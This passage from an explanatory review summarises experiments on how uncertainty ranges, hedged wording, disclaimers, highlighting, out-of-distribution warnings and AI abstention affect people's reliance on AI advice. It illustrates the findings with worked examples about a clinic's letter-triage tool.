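In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses. Half read that the uncertainty came from the data, and half that it came from the AI's lack of knowledge. People relied less on wider ranges, but the stated source made no significant difference (*p* = 0.95). Wider ranges may have reduced reliance more when the stated source was lack of knowledge (*p* = 0.08).

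In the second experiment, another 80 people each priced 16 homes. One group saw only the range, and the other also saw a separate rating for each kind of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was about the same in both groups, at 0.48 and 0.45. In the group with ratings, the average weight of advice fell from 0.88 when both ratings were "very low" to 0.18 when both were "very high". At each level, reliance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of uncertainty.

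These results do not show that people cannot use the distinction. In the first experiment, the simulated AI's errors grew with the width of the range in the same way for both groups, so treating the two kinds alike was sensible. Participants also had to decide only how far to move towards the advice, whereas a clinician has other options, such as phoning the family doctor or asking a specialist. The experiments therefore did not test the distinction where it would be most useful.

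An explanation can also help people decide when to be careful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants who were given the sources of a model's uncertainty said they used them to "judge when to trust the system less". Such self-reports are weaker evidence than better decisions would be.

Users' experience with a system can affect their reliance on it as much as the way it displays uncertainty. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. Different ways of presenting the uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly, but drivers were more likely to maintain or increase their reliance if they thought they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted. A clinician rarely gets such quick feedback, because she may not learn for months whether a patient labeled "routine" should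 have been labeled "urgent".

### Hedges and fluent answers

A language model can express doubt in words instead of a number. Kim and colleagues tested hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" in 2024. According to a summary by Holstein and colleagues, people relied on the model less and performed better when it used these hedges. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

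Small changes in wording can alter meaning as well as tone. In preliminary experiments for *Rel-A.I* (2024), "I'm certain it's" and "It's certain it's" differed significantly in meaning. The first describes the speaker's knowledge, and the second describes the facts. A developer who changes "I'm not sure this is urgent" to "It is uncertain whether this is urgent" may lead a clinician to attribute the uncertainty to the letter rather than the tool.

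A hedge also has to appear on the outputs that are more likely to be wrong. If the clinic's tool hedged only on the 500 letters with a 20% error rate, the clinician would know which ones to read. Beginning every recommendation with "I'm not sure, but" would be no more informative than a general notice of error.

When an answer has no hedges, people may infer confidence from its style. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between the accuracy people perceived and the model's actual accuracy.

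*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar mismatch. People were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. They had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would have done much better by following it.

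### Disclaimers, highlighting and implicit answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three signals in a randomised trial with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. They gave a first answer, received advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Right answers earned a small bonus.

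The researchers chose in advance which advice was good and which was bad. On the LSAT questions, half of the advice was wrong. On the jars, it ranged from far too low to far too high. One group received the advice as it was, and the others received one of these versions:

- **Disclaimer.** Every answer ended with a reminder to verify the information, because the model might lack context.
- **Highlighting.** Words to which the model had assigned a probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those between about 37% and 61% in pink.
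- **Implicit answer.** The advice gave the reasoning but not the conclusion, so people had to work it out.

In cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, the researchers calculated how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice. They divided the first rate by the second to get a ratio of appropriate reliance. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often.

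| Signal | LSAT questions | Jars |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Less overreliance and less underreliance, with a significantly better ratio | No significant improvement in the ratio |
| Highlighting | Significantly less overreliance, but no significant improvement in the ratio | People were significantly less likely to adopt good advice fully |
| Implicit answer | Significantly less overreliance, but no significant improvement in the ratio | Less overreliance, but more underreliance if any move towards the advice counts as reliance |

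Reducing overreliance did not always improve reliance overall, because people often became more sceptical of all advice. Suppose clinicians disagree with a tool on 200 letters, and the tool is right about 100 of them and the clinicians are right about the other 100. At first, the clinicians accept 80 of the tool's right recommendations and 60 of its wrong ones, so they end up right on 120 letters. After a warning, they accept 60 right recommendations and 40 wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen by a third, but they are still right on 120 letters.

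The ratio of appropriate reliance has a similar weakness. In this example, it rises from 1.33 to 1.5 even though the clinicians make no fewer errors. If they accepted 10 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones, the ratio would be 2, but they would be right on only 105 letters. The disclaimer's result on the LSAT questions is more encouraging because both kinds of mistake became less common.

Even so, none of the signals significantly changed final accuracy on either task. Across all groups, LSAT accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have been 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it. Some participants also became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed these mistakes.

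The disclaimer's success may not last or generalise. Everyone answered the same two LSAT questions, and the disclaimer was new to participants. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. The disclaimer also did not improve reliance in the jar task, and earlier experiments on general warnings had mixed results.

Highlighting may have failed partly because a word's probability is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Holstein and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers worked more efficiently when code that was likely to be wrong was highlighted, but highlighting based on the model's word probabilities did not help them.

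General scepticism does more harm if the AI is better than the people it advises. The clinician in the earlier example disagreed with the tool on 500 letters, and the tool was right about 320 of them. If she had always followed the tool until a warning made her reject its advice at random in 10% of disagreements, she would avoid 18 errors but introduce 32. In the trial's LSAT task, where half of the advice was wrong, random rejection would have done much less harm. A signal for a mostly accurate tool therefore has to be more selective than one that prevents as many errors as it causes in such a trial.

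### Out-of-distribution warnings

People may need OOD warnings because they do not reliably become more careful with unfamiliar inputs. In a 2021 randomised experiment, Chiang and Yin found that people relied on a machine learning model more on OOD data than on familiar data, although models often do worse on OOD data.

People may also contribute more when the inputs are unfamiliar to the AI. Liu, Lai and Tan published experiments the same year in which people with AI help usually did worse than the AI alone on familiar data, but the gap was smaller on OOD data. This is a reason to involve a person when a detector flags an input, if they know something the AI does not.

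A developer could convert the OOD score into a confidence score. Researchers who did this for health apps found that participants used results with high confidence scores to make medical decisions and disregarded those with low scores. However, disregarding a result is wise only if it is likely to be wrong, and an OOD score alone does not establish that.

It is safer to describe what the detector measured. A clinician who reads "This letter is unlike those used to train the tool" can infer that the published error rate may not apply. "40% confidence" implies that somebody has checked how often the tool is right about letters with that score. The percentage is more useful than the description if the developer has done that check, but otherwise it presents a novelty score as an error rate.

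### What alarm research predicts

A flag is a kind of alarm. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people respond to alarms at about the rate they expect them to be true, which is called probability matching. If half of the alarms are false, they respond to roughly half.

The clinic's detector flags 670 letters, 180 of them correctly, so its flag precision is 27%. A clinician who used probability matching would read only 27% of the flagged letters, or about 180. If she chose them at random, she would find about 48 errors and miss the other 132. But if a missed error counts as a loss of 100 and a check as a loss of 1, leaving a flagged letter unread has an expected loss of 27, so she should read them all.

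If the tool improved until it got only 20 letters wrong, matching would do even more harm. The same detector would raise 517 flags, 18 of them correct. The clinician would read 18 of the 517 flagged letters and probably find no errors, although each flagged letter would still have an expected loss of 3.5, more than the cost of a check.

False alarms can also make users less likely to respond to later alarms. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research on clinical decision support in which large numbers of recommendations caused alert fatigue and substantially lowered acceptance. It also describes a study in which radiologists found AI recommendations so burdensome to evaluate that two of three departments stopped using them in their final judgements.

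When errors are rare, long runs of false alarms are likely. With a flag precision of 3.5%, a clinician has about a 49% chance of reading 20 flagged letters without finding an error. She might reasonably conclude that the detector is useless, even though it catches 90% of errors. She would be less likely to give up on it if the display showed that about one flag in 29 is correct and why flagged letters are still worth reading.

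Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids in 2007 and estimated that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid. When errors are rare, whether a detector meets that threshold can depend on how reliability is defined. The clinic's original detector classifies 9,490 of 10,000 recommendations correctly, so by that measure it is about 95% reliable, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% reliable and useless. If reliability means flag precision, the clinic's detector scores only 27%, below that threshold, yet reading all the flagged letters costs far less than reading all the letters or none.

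The 70% estimate therefore gives no usable cut-off for rare AI errors. The findings on how people respond to false alarms seem more likely to apply here, because a clinician with a long queue has the same reason to ignore alarms that are usually false. But she can often check a flagged letter in a few minutes, whereas someone monitoring a machine may have to interrupt another task immediately. Low flag precision should be less harmful when checking is quick and the clinic allows time for it. A clinic can test this by recording how many flagged letters clinicians read and whether that number falls over several months.

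### Warning or abstaining

A tool can withhold a recommendation instead of attaching a warning to it. Wolczynski and colleagues studied how this affects whether people accept later advice. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. For each one, they chose an option, received a message from an AI and could then change their choice.

One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when the advice was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions the AI displayed "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The table gives the share of people who switched to the recommended option on those two decisions.

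| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups, but the fall among people with lower self-ratings was not significant on its own. The researchers suggest that people who consider themselves experts find it tiring to keep comparing advice with their own judgement, and that abstention gives them a rest. Participants' reports of mental burden support this, although they gave these reports only after the tasks.

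The experiment did not test whether abstaining prevents errors, because all the advice was sound and the AI abstained at random. Accepting advice did not always improve a decision, because each question had two good options and, if an expert had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other. The group that always received advice also got two such suggestions in place of the abstentions, so some of its experts may have grown tired of unnecessary advice.

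It is also worrying that self-rated experts became more willing to accept the AI's advice even though it abstained at random, regardless of whether its advice would have been right. If the clinic's tool abstained on the wrong letters, clinicians might still take the abstentions as a sign that its other recommendations were reliable, and check them less carefully.

The case for abstaining is strongest when clinicians would ignore a warning. Suppose a clinician gets 5% of flagged letters wrong when she reads them herself, and the tool flags 670. If the share she reads matches the flag precision, she reads 180 and accepts the tool's recommendation on the other 490, which leaves about 141 errors. If the tool withholds all 670 recommendations, she must read every letter and makes about 34 errors. Abstaining also prevents a doubtful recommendation from influencing her before she has formed her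 own view.

Showing a doubtful recommendation with a warning can be better than withholding it, because the recommendation may still be useful. If the clinician got 30% of the flagged letters wrong on her own, withholding the recommendations would lead to 201 errors, compared with 180 if she accepted them all. A warning also lets an inexperienced user see the recommendation and ask a colleague about it. If the tool withholds its recommendations and nobody has time to read the letters, an urgent patient may wait longer than if the tool had marked the letter "urgent, but uncertain".

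Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which messages refusing requests for safety reasons frustrated users. Those users had asked for something the system would not provide, so the finding may not apply when a tool reports that it cannot read a letter. An explanation such as "The second page is illegible" would be more useful to the clinician than "No advice available" because the clinician could act on it.

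A clinic could also combine the two by hiding a doubtful recommendation until the clinician has recorded her own view. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* cites evidence that delaying an AI's suggestion significantly reduces overreliance. The clinician would have to read every flagged letter, as with abstention, but she could still use the recommendation to catch her own mistakes. If the recommendation differed from her view, she would need to know how often the tool is right about similar letters, or she might keep her first answer.
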